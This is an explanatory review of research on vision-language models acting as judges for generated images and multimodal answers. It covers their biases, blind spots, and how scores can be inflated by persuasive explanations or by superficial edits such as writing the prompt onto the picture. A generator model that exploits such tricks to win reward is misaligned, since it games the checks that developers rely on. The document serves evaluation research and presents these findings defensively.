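A single accuracy figure cannot show whether a judge values the same things as people. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) therefore had more than 40 raters compare pairs of images overall and on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present. Judges then rated the same pairs on the same five-step scale.

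GPT-4o was the best of the general models, but its overall ratings had a kappa of only 0.176 and a correlation of 0.461 with the human ratings. It did best on object presence (kappa 0.229) and worst on style (0.110). Only one person rated each pair, so the main data can't show how well people agree with each other on the same pair. However, the researchers also compared some of these ratings, all made by AI researchers, with ratings from college students. Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 across the categories, so even the lowest agreement between the two groups was higher than GPT-4o's best.

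The judges also seemed to weigh the qualities differently than people did. People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every quality except whether the requested objects were present, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings were closely tied to that quality. A generator trained on such a judge would probably learn to include every object in the prompt but give less weight to style and visible artifacts than people do.

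The judges failed most clearly at anatomy. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered human bodies from a 3D model, half of them with impossible joint positions, and asked whether each body was anatomically correct. A human evaluator was right 78.2% of the time. GPT-4o scored 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, barely better than guessing, and the best model trained for the task reached only 57.6%. The judges often rejected natural but dynamic poses, such as a person kicking a football. When they were asked to estimate the joint angles first, their estimates were reasonable but their verdicts did not improve.

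GPT-4o scored 75.2% at judging whether two objects were in the right positions relative to each other, and the human evaluator scored 99%. A model trained for this task reached 91.2%, so training helped much more with composition than with anatomy. These general models all date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. Still, a developer training a generator of human figures should test anatomy separately.

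### What a high agreement score leaves open

A larger share of easy items can raise an agreement score without the judge being better. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. Its accuracy is 77.5% if half of the pairs are easy, and 88% if 80% are. In Multimodal RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 87.2% on short questions, where the rejected answer was wrong, but 69.0% on preferences between longer answers that were both correct or both incorrect.

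Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) report that the judge in *GenOlympiad*, their benchmark of 801 difficult prompts for image generators, agreed with people on 94.7% of easy yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows many dice. For hard questions, such as how many dice there are, a VLM helps to mark each object and an ordinary program counts the marks, because the judge would often be wrong if asked directly. The 94.7% is therefore no evidence that the judge could count the dice by itself.

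Reinforcement learning requires a judge to compare a group of outputs from the same generator, which is harder than comparing outputs from different generators. For text-to-image generation, Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from different models but only 70.4% of pairs from the same model. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. An open judge of this size is practical to run throughout training, but 59.1% is not far above chance. Developers should look first at the same-model figure, although accuracy in training should be somewhat higher because a real group would also contain some of the easy pairs that the benchmark filtered out.

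An average can also hide a consistent bias. In the reasoning task, some pairs compared a reply containing an image with a text-only reply. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the better reply contained an image, but only 38.9% when the better reply was text-only. Asking a judge repeatedly does little to correct such errors. When Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts, accuracy rose by about 1 point for the GPT and Gemini models they tested and not at all for Qwen3-VL. This fits Lambert's description of AI preferences as low-noise and high-bias. Two judges with the same average may also have different weaknesses. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on separate halves of the same data. The models tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

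Finally, an agreement test covers only outputs that people have already labelled. Training then shifts the generator toward whatever the judge overrates. Suppose a judge overrates glossy, oversaturated pictures, and these make up 2% of the generator's images at the start. The flaw will hardly affect the initial agreement score. If training raises the share to 50%, the same judge will be wrong far more often. Developers therefore need fresh human labels for outputs from later stages of training.

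A judge's benchmark score partly predicts how well it selects outputs from a fixed generator. Hu and colleagues had seven judges pick the best of eight outputs, and the judges' benchmark scores correlated above 0.8 with the quality of their picks on all four tasks, although Li and colleagues found no such link among their own reward models. Using GPT-5 to choose raised the image generator FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench from 73% to 79%. But picking the best of eight exploits a judge's weaknesses much less than thousands of training updates do.

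## Testing whether a judge looks at the image or trusts the text

A judge can agree with people on most pairs of answers and still make little use of the image. The better answer is often the clearer and more detailed one, so a judge that only reads the answers will often pick correctly. *Text dominance* is a judge's tendency to decide from the wording of an answer rather than the image. It matters for training because learning to word answers more convincingly is probably easier for a generator than learning to read images better.

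### Judging again without the image

The simplest test is to remove the image and run the benchmark again. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) did this with six VLMs on MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench, two benchmarks of answers about images. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o chose the human-preferred answer 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. The image added 3.2 points to its score on VL-RewardBench. No model gained much more than 4 points on either benchmark, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did 1 point better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

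However, a judge can use the images and still gain little accuracy from them. If the image corrects a judge's verdict on 15 pairs out of 100 but makes it wrong on 14 others, accuracy rises by only 1 point, although 29 verdicts changed. The gain will also be small on a benchmark where the wording alone reveals the better answer in most pairs, even if the judge examines every image closely. The small gains do show that a respectable score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a judge used the images.

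### Informativeness bias

To find out what the judges relied on instead, Zou and colleagues looked at *informativeness*, which they define as how much an answer adds to a minimal reply through explanations, facts, context or examples. In one case, the question was what a park is called, but the photograph doesn't show its name. One answer said that the name isn't visible, while the other gave an invented name and said it was written on a bench. The judge chose the invented name. When the researchers asked the same model directly, it correctly answered that the name could not be determined.

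To measure this, they had GPT-4o read each question and its two answers without the image and pick the more informative answer, regardless of correctness. They then separated the pairs in which people preferred that answer from those in which people preferred the other one:

informativeness bias = accuracy when the more informative answer is better − accuracy when it is worse

GPT-4o judged 85.3% of pairs on MLLM-as-a-Judge correctly when the more informative answer was better, but only 26.3%, far below chance, when it was worse. The difference is a bias of 59.0 points. In the paper's main comparison of models, this bias ranged from 41 to 59 points, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at the lower end.

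Overall accuracy understates this weakness because the more informative answer was worse in only 32% of the pairs. If it were worse in half of them, GPT-4o's accuracy would fall from 66.5% to about 56%.

The method may exaggerate GPT-4o's own bias. GPT-4o's opinion about which answer is more informative is close to a judgement of quality made without the image, so sorting the pairs by that opinion partly sorts them by whether GPT-4o would reach the right verdict from the text alone. But Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and LLaVA-1.6-34B, which had no part in the sorting, also had gaps of 53 and 60 points.

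The judges seem to have used the image, but too little to overcome their preference for detailed answers. Having the image improved their accuracy more when the more informative answer was the worse one, and removing it increased the bias by up to 18.6 points.

### How much of the bias is length

Informative answers tend to be long, and language models used as judges are known to favour long answers. Zou and colleagues therefore measured length bias in the same way, as accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was better minus accuracy on pairs where it was worse. GPT-4o's length bias was 32.9 points, well below its informativeness bias of 59.0.

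They also made a version of the benchmark in which the two answers in each pair had nearly the same length. The informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6-34B. Equalising length removed between 17% and 39% of the bias. Telling the judge to ignore length, or trimming the answers to equal length, will probably leave most of the bias in place.

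### BIRCH: correcting the answers before comparing them

Since the judges could often answer the questions themselves, one remedy is to have the judge write its own answer first and use it as a reference. With GPT-4o, this improved judgments when the more informative answer was worse, but made them less accurate when that answer was better. In the second case, the judge rejected correct details because its own answer had left them out.

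Zou and colleagues designed BIRCH to avoid this. It has three steps:

1. The judge checks both answers against the image and corrects or removes whatever the image does not support. In one example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model cannot be confirmed.
2. The judge merges the corrected answers into a single reference text, the "anchor", which keeps the valid details of both.
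3. The judge compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge, in percent.

| Method | All pairs | More informative answer better | More informative answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |

Across eight models and both benchmarks, BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points. Models with weak vision gained least, because they overlook errors when they write the anchor. BIRCH roughly doubled judging time, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds per pair with an 8-billion-parameter model, which is acceptable for labelling preference pairs once but slow for reinforcement learning. It leaves much of the bias in place. When the more informative answer was worse, GPT-4o still chose it more than half the time.

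### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

An informative answer differs from a brief one in many ways, so comparing the two does not show which difference persuades the judge. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, kept the answer fixed and changed only the accompanying explanation. Their benchmark, JUPE, has 180 main questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judges then rated each answer on a four-step scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct, without seeing the right answer.

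The judges saw each answer alone or with one of several explanations. One was the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written along with its answer. Another was a plain justification written afterwards. A third was a deliberately persuasive argument, for which the researchers used 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and time pressure. The table shows the percentage of answers the judges rejected, averaged over all 14.

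| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

The judges were already poor at catching wrong answers, and every kind of explanation made them worse. But they also rejected fewer correct answers when given an explanation, so they may simply have become more lenient. Persuasive rhetoric had no more effect than a plain justification.

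Signal detection theory separates leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong. It uses the function z, which converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with z(0.5) = 0. Discriminability, d′, measures how well a judge tells wrong answers from correct ones. The criterion, c, measures how readily it rejects an answer of either kind:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

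c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

Without an explanation, the average rates give:

z(0.424) = −0.192 and z(0.233) = −0.729, so d′ = 0.54 and c = −0.46

With a chain of thought, they give:

z(0.286) = −0.565 and z(0.117) = −1.190, so d′ = 0.63 and c = −0.88

The judges accepted far more answers of both kinds and told them apart about as well as before. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge separately and then averaged them. This gives an average shift in c of −0.45 rather than −0.42, because z is not linear and so the order of averaging matters. The average change in d′ is +0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to +0.31, so d′ may not have changed.

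Such a shift barely changes accuracy, which fell from 58.3% to about 56.5% because the additional correct answers that the judges accepted nearly made up for the additional wrong ones. Developers need to report the two rejection rates separately to detect this problem.

### What the explanation has to contain

Two control conditions suggest that the judges responded to the content of the explanations. An empty explanation, which referred to "key visual elements" without naming any, made the judges slightly stricter on average (c rose by 0.08). An explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter (c rose by 0.95). The explanation therefore had to support the particular answer, though it did not have to be true.

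Judges accepted some wrong answers even to questions they could answer correctly themselves. The researchers also collected 70 easy questions and had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to them. The judges answered 93.2% of the questions correctly when asked directly. They rejected 83.7% of the wrong answers when these came without an explanation, but only about 77% when they came with a persuasive one.

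In group-relative training, a judge's added leniency would cancel if every output in a group came with an equally plausible explanation, as the language prior does among images for the same prompt. But some explanations are more convincing than others, so a wrong answer with a convincing explanation may score higher than a bare correct one, and the generator would then learn to produce convincing explanations. This is an inference, since Cai and colleagues did not train a generator, but their results with six open judges make it more worrying. Explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 14 points on a 100-point scale when the judge saw the answer and the explanation as separate items, and by 20 to 23 points when the two formed one continuous response, as they usually do in a generator's output.

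### The two judges that resisted

The open judges changed most. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 40.6% of wrong answers when they had no explanation and 12.5% when they came with a chain of thought. Of the 14 judges, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more lenient, and their results differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter with any explanation, including the empty one, so the content seems to have had little influence. With a chain of thought, it rejected 63.5% of wrong answers, up from 61.5%.

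GPT-5.6 Luna distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better when it saw an explanation, and a chain of thought raised its rejection of wrong answers from 28.1% to 34.4%. But its d′ also rose by 0.29 with the empty explanation, which is hard to interpret. On a separate set of questions about everyday photographs, however, plain justifications made Luna more lenient. Its rejection rate fell from 75.0% to 70.8% for wrong answers and from 14.2% to 7.5% for correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed less, and its rejection rate for wrong answers in that set fell from 92.5% to 90.8%.

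Stronger judges may therefore be less susceptible, but low susceptibility on one dataset does not guarantee it on another. Cai and colleagues set the proprietary judges' reasoning to the lowest level available, and these judges might do better with more. More reasoning is unlikely to solve the problem for weaker judges. When six open judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 8 to 14 points.

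### Changing the judge's instructions

Cai and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the instructions of ten judges. With the original instructions, the judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 24.4% of those that came with a persuasive one. Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised the rejection rate for answers with persuasive explanations to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might bias them or that it might be persuasive, or asking them to summarise it first, had almost no effect on average.

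Even the best of these instructions recovered less than half of the loss, and it worked mainly by making judges stricter. With it, Gemma 3-12B rejected 48.5% of wrong answers, up from 25.8%, but also 24.8% of correct answers, up from 9.8%. Its d′ stayed at 0.64, so it was no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

When only the final answer matters, developers can hide the explanation from the judge. This restores the stricter criterion, but there is no reason in the figures to expect the judge to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers can't hide the explanation if the judge must also assess the reasoning.

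### When a judge misses the edit

The judge's use of the image can also be tested by editing the picture. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, examine a test of this kind and argue that it can make a judge look worse than it is. For each image, they prepared a correct piece of reasoning and a copy with one false claim about the image. They then edited the image so that the false claim became true. A judge that relies on the image should now change its verdict on that text:

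grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image

A judge that never looks at the image scores 0. But a judge can also score near 0 if it reads the original image correctly but misses the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the *perceptibility confound*. To separate the two cases, they added a detection test, which measures how often the judge, given the unedited image, scores the correct text above the one with the false claim. If the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that ignores the image cannot score the correct one higher more than half the time on average.

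One of their datasets consists of 22 maps of the United States, each with one state highlighted, and the text names that state's capital. The edit highlights a different state, the one whose capital appears in the false text. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its verdict on 9 maps after the edit and on 1 after re-encoding, so its grounding score was 8/22, or 0.36. On the unedited maps, it preferred the correct text in 16 cases, a detection rate of 0.73. Under the paper's assumptions, the difference shows how much more often the judge misreads the edited image than the original:

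missed edits = detection rate − grounding score − changes after re-encoding = 0.73 − 0.36 − 0.05 = 0.32

The judge thus appears to have read the relevant detail on 73% of the original maps but only 41% of the edited ones. The 73% figure matters more for training, where the judge will see unedited images.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets. In six of the 36 judge-dataset combinations, the grounding score was below 0.20 while the detection rate was above 0.5, so anyone relying on the grounding score alone would have wrongly concluded that the judge ignored the image. The clearest case was Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on the maps, which preferred the correct text every time but had a grounding score of 0. Its numerical scores changed after the edit but rarely crossed the threshold between acceptance and rejection, so the change rarely showed up in its yes-or-no verdicts.

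The limit of 0.5 is approximate. On the maps, one judge given no image still preferred the correct text 64% of the time, so the texts may have contained clues. A perfect detection rate is well above 64%, but the cases just above 0.5 are less certain.

If the argument is right, judges do not ignore images, but they may still use them poorly. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about 54% of edits to details that it could otherwise read. Average detection rates ranged from 0.48 for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to 0.87 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model tested. GPT-4o averaged 0.65.

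Neither measure reliably predicted which judges would choose well among several candidates. When the judges picked the best of several texts about a chart, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose one with a false visual claim 11% of the time and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision 71% of the time. Claude made the fewest such errors, although its detection rate on charts was 0.21, the lowest of the judges compared. Choosing among candidates is much closer to what a judge does in training, so developers should test it directly.

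### A missing image and a wrong image

Khanbayov and Kurban also object to testing judges by removing the image. Their four proprietary judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank, but in only 57% when it was an unrelated picture. For four open general-purpose judges, the figures were 24% and 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most extreme case, at 90% with a blank image and 33% with an unrelated one. A judge that changes its verdict when the image is blank may be responding only to its absence, so substituting an unrelated image is a better check of whether the judge uses the image's content.

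Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, ran both tests on a much larger scale, with 26 judges and 1,804 examples from 29 existing benchmarks. They selected and rewrote the questions so that answering them requires the image. The judge gives each response a score from 1 to 10, first with the original inputs and then after a change that ought to lower it:

deviation = (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

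If a response scores 9 with the right image and 5 with a black one, the deviation is 4/8 = 0.5. A deviation of 1 means the score fell all the way to 1, and an increase in score counts as 0. The table shows average deviations for some of the judges. All the proprietary models in it used their reasoning mode.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
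| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct (open) | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct (open) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.99 |

Every judge in the table detected when the response did not fit the question, but only some detected when it did not fit the image. At a deviation of 0.19, a response that GPT-5.1 first scored at 9 would still get about 7.5 with a black image. Even when Lee and colleagues removed both the question and the image, GPT-5.1's average deviation was only 0.20.

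A judge could do well on these tests by lowering its score after any change to the input, so Lee and colleagues also made changes that should not affect the score, such as altering the look of the image or adding a caption to the question. Gemini 3 Pro's scores stayed fairly stable, at 0.89 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means no change. Its low scores for missing and wrong images are therefore not due to general instability.

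Having a judge reason before its verdict does not reliably solve the problem. With a black image, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's deviation from 0.54 to 0.68, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B had a deviation of only 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary version.

The two papers report opposite results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khanbayov and Kurban found that it reacted much more to a blank image than to an unrelated one, while Lee and colleagues found the reverse. The first paper counts changed verdicts, the second measures how far scores fall, and they use different tasks. A judge's reaction to a missing or wrong image is therefore not fixed, so developers should measure it on the task they intend to train for.

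Giving a judge more visual evidence can also make its verdicts worse if it can't interpret that evidence. *BrowserArena* (2025), in which people compare AI agents that carry out tasks on the web, found that adding recordings of the agents' screens lowered a VLM judge's agreement with the human verdicts.

### Training a judge on isolated visual errors

A judge may accept a false claim about an image because it misreads the image, or because it follows the response even though it can read the image correctly. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often each happens. They gave judges a correct response and a copy with one visual detail altered, such as colour, count or position. Whenever a judge failed to prefer the correct response, they asked it about that detail directly. They counted the error as a misreading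 if the judge answered wrongly, and as following the response if it answered correctly.

| Judge | Correct choices | Errors from misreading the image | Errors from following the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

In more than half of their errors, the first two judges could answer the question about the image, so better vision alone would not have prevented these errors. The judges also did much better when the altered response contained faulty reasoning as well as a visual error, presumably because they could detect the faulty reasoning from the text. A test whose bad answers each have several kinds of flaws will therefore overestimate how well a judge checks the image.

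Park and colleagues propose Perception-Judge as a remedy. They took correct responses from an existing preference dataset and had a model write two worse versions of each. One changes a visual detail but keeps the reasoning fluent and intact, and the other also damages the reasoning. An automatic check discards versions in which the change failed. The three responses have a known order, from the correct one to the one with both errors, so no person has to label them.

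They then trained the judge itself with GRPO, in which it produces several rankings of the same responses. The reward depends on the Levenshtein distance between each ranking and the correct one, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Because the response with only a visual error must rank below the correct response, the judge cannot get the full reward by checking the reasoning alone.

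Training reduced errors from following the response from 14.1% to 7.6%, and also reduced misreadings. The test in the table uses the same kind of altered response as the training data, so it may overstate the improvement. However, Park and colleagues also report gains on broader judge benchmarks of up to 11% in ranking several responses with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking and 15% in the accuracy of single scores with Flex-Judge-7B. The training data cover details that a response gets wrong, so training may help less with details that a response leaves out.

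## Finding the errors a judge misses in generated images

Park and colleagues tested judges with texts that contained one wrong visual detail. The same idea works for generated images, with the error in the picture instead of the text. A *perturbation test* takes a good image, introduces one known error and checks whether the judge gives the altered image a worse verdict. For example, if the prompt asks for a silver knife to the right of a basket, an editing model moves the knife to the left and changes nothing else.

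Agreement benchmarks measure how often a judge is wrong, but two images from different generators usually differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what the judge missed. In a perturbation test, the error is known in advance, so the results can reveal a *blind spot*, a kind of visual error that a judge regularly fails to detect or penalise. Blind spots matter because training does not discourage errors that leave the reward unchanged, even malformed objects.

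### How FOCUS introduces errors

In April 2026, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, presented FOCUS, a perturbation test with more than 4,000 checked cases and 40 kinds of change. Somewhat over half of the cases concern generated images: 1,844 contain an error and 519 a harmless edit. The researchers made them in four steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro Image generated pictures for 750 prompts from seven existing benchmarks, and people checked the results.
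2. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked at each prompt and picture and wrote an instruction for introducing a particular kind of error.
3. Gemini 3 Pro Image edited the picture accordingly.
4. Annotators compared the two versions side by side. They kept subtle but meaningful errors, rejected failed or overly obvious ones, and labelled edits that did not contradict the prompt as harmless.

The errors fall into four groups. *Visual fidelity* errors are wrong objects, counts, attributes or positions, such as two bananas instead of one. *Scene coherence* errors are elements that do not belong together, such as a flat cartoon bridge in a realistic forest. A trampoline that does not sag under a bowling ball is a *physical plausibility* error, and a parking sign that reads "RESERVEB" is a *text rendering* error.

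The annotators rejected obvious errors, so the results measure how well judges detect subtle ones and don't measure what share of all errors a judge would miss in a generator's ordinary output.

### Scoring one image or comparing two

Khan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model Qwen3.5-397B. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. When a judge scored images one at a time, from 1 to 5, an error counted as missed if the flawed copy got the same score as the original. When the judge compared the two images, an error counted as missed if it didn't choose the original. When the judge scored the flawed copy with the original as a reference, a perfect score counted as a miss. The table shows the percentage of errors missed in generated images.

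| Judge | Single score, plain | Single score, named criteria | Comparison, plain | Comparison, named criteria | Score with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.2 | 33.0 | 31.5 | 17.7 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.8 | 46.5 | 32.8 | 25.9 | 27.8 |

The judges missed about half of the errors when they simply scored one image at a time. They missed 18% to 26% when they compared two images on named criteria, such as prompt adherence and image quality. A general grading rubric without separate criteria hardly helped in either format. The judges did better on text about images, missing 32% to 44% of errors when they simply scored one text at a time and 12% to 16% when they compared two on named criteria.

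The gap between the formats is somewhat smaller than it looks in the table. A judge that picks a winner at random would choose the original half of the time, while one that gives every image the same score would miss every error. Named criteria also have a built-in advantage in single scoring, because an error counted as missed only if the scores on all the relevant criteria stayed the same. In training, developers usually combine the criteria into one reward, so a small drop on one criterion may have little effect.

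Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest miss rate in every column, but it also wrote the editing instructions, which may have given it an advantage.

### What harmless edits reveal

A judge whose scores fluctuate at random would appear to detect many errors. The harmless edits provide a check, since the score should stay the same. Subtracting the published percentages for unchanged scores from 100 gives the share of scores that changed under plain single scoring:

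| Judge | Changed after an error | Changed after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.2% | 31.7% |

The scores changed only 8.5 to 13.5 percentage points more often after an error than after a harmless edit. Named criteria did little to widen this gap. With them, GPT-5.4's scores changed after 66.0% of errors, but also after 57.0% of harmless edits. The improvement in the first table may therefore come largely from scores changing more easily after any edit.

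These percentages count any change in score, whether up or down. If scores mostly fell after errors but moved in both directions after harmless edits, the judges are better than the gap suggests. But a score that rose after an error also counted as a detection.

When comparing two equally good images, the judges often picked a winner even though the instructions allowed a tie. With named criteria, they rated an original and a harmlessly edited copy as equal in only 11% to 19% of cases. Arbitrary choices only add noise to preference data, but a consistent preference for the original would be worse. The editing model may leave slight traces in every image it edits, so a judge that favors images without those traces would seem to detect errors it had actually missed. The published figures do not show which image won.

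### The hardest and easiest errors

Averaged over the four judges, errors of physical plausibility were the hardest to detect, both in single scoring and in comparisons. Errors of scene coherence were the easiest, presumably because a clash of styles is visible at a glance. Text errors were unusually hard to detect when a reference image was provided. The error categories overlap, however. For example, a prism that fails to split white light is classed as an object used absurdly, but it could equally count as a violation of physics.

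More reasoning did not reliably help. The figures above come from the highest reasoning setting. When Khan and colleagues repeated the most successful form of single scoring at lower settings, medium worked best. For comparisons, low or medium was generally better than high. They could not explain this because they could not see the judges' reasoning. More reasoning will not reveal an error that a judge never perceives, but this does not explain why it sometimes made verdicts worse.

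Judges also sometimes described an error without lowering the score. Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the Gemini judge's explanations for any mention of a mistake. It found such cases more often in single scoring than in comparisons. Counting them as detections improved the results only slightly, so most of the missed errors were not mentioned in the explanations either.

### Visible defects and the threshold for reporting them

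Most errors in FOCUS contradict the prompt. Generated images can also contain *artifacts*, visible defects such as a sixth finger or an arm that merges with a table. In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs recognise artifacts. They collected 475 generated images with one conspicuous defect each and 356 real photographs with similar content, then asked 20 VLMs whether each image contained an obvious artifact. The table includes the four judges from FOCUS and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

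| Model | Defective images flagged | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 0% |

People flagged every defective image and almost no photographs. The models differ greatly in how readily they report a defect. Gemini 3.1 Pro does so much more readily than the smaller Flash Lite, but it is hardly better at distinguishing defective images from photographs (discriminability d′ of 2.50 versus 2.46).

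Even these d′ values may overstate how well the models detect defects, because a model can also separate the two sets by recognising which images are generated. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. They took 119 generated images that they had previously copied and edited to add a defect in one body region, but showed only the originals. They asked three questions about where the defect was and what it looked like, and the correct answer to each was "none of these". Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a nonexistent defect at least once for every image. GPT-5.4 answered all three questions correctly for 20.2% of the images, and people did so for 99.2%.

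A judge can also flag a defective image for the wrong reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged nearly all of the defective images but correctly identified the location and nature of the defect in only 53.3% of them. An image editor that relied on its explanations would often try to repair the wrong place.

GPT-5.4 reported hardly any artifacts in this test, yet it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in the FOCUS comparisons. The tests use different errors, but a likely reason for the difference is that a judge comparing two images doesn't have to decide how bad a defect must be before it counts.

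The same leniency affects ratings. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a VLM judge's ratings of relevance to the prompt had a rank correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, about the same as between people. On artifacts, the judge agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, and its scores were too high. It penalized unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts too lightly.

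### Superficial changes that raise the score

In the tests so far, researchers make an image worse and check whether its score falls. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, instead made superficial changes that do not improve how well an image matches its prompt, and checked whether the score from a large vision-language model (LVLM) rose.

The study used 500 DALL-E 3 pictures, many of them intentionally mismatched to the prompt, and had eight judges score them from 0 to 5. The changes to the pictures included higher brightness, black borders, boxes drawn around objects, the words "Reference Image", and the entire prompt written across the picture. The table shows average scores for indoor scenes, which were among the two subject areas, out of five, most susceptible to these changes.

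| Judge | Original | Brighter | Black border | Prompt written on image | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 3.17 | 2.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 2.30 | 1.42 |

Writing the prompt on the image was the most dependable trick. It raised each of the eight judges' average scores in all five subject areas, by 4% to 7% for GPT-4.1 and by up to 110% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Boxes had a larger effect on GPT-4o, whose average for indoor scenes rose by 80%, but they slightly lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's. A beauty filter on pictures of people raised four judges' scores and lowered the other four's.

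The small gains from brightness are weak evidence of a real effect. Hwang and colleagues tried 16 brightness settings and reported the most effective one for each judge and subject area. Even if brightness had no effect, the best of 16 settings would usually show some increase by chance. The same objection applies less to the written prompt, for which they tried five positions, and does not apply to the boxes, which they drew only once.

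Warnings in the judge's instructions barely helped. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, writing the prompt on the image raised the average score by 5.8% under the ordinary instructions, 5.3% when the judge was told to ignore superficial changes that do not affect the match with the prompt, and 6.0% when it was asked to reason step by step. Adding black borders raised the score by 10.4%, 10.1% and 7.4%, respectively.

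Superficial changes also swayed the judge when it compared two images. Hwang and colleagues generated a second image for every prompt and had GPT-4.1-mini compare it with the original. In four of the five subject areas, the originals won no more often than the second images. The originals won more often in all four after the researchers made a superficial change to them.

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size in current models. But the test is easy to repeat, and an image generator could plausibly learn to write the prompt into the picture.

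### Why judges miss errors

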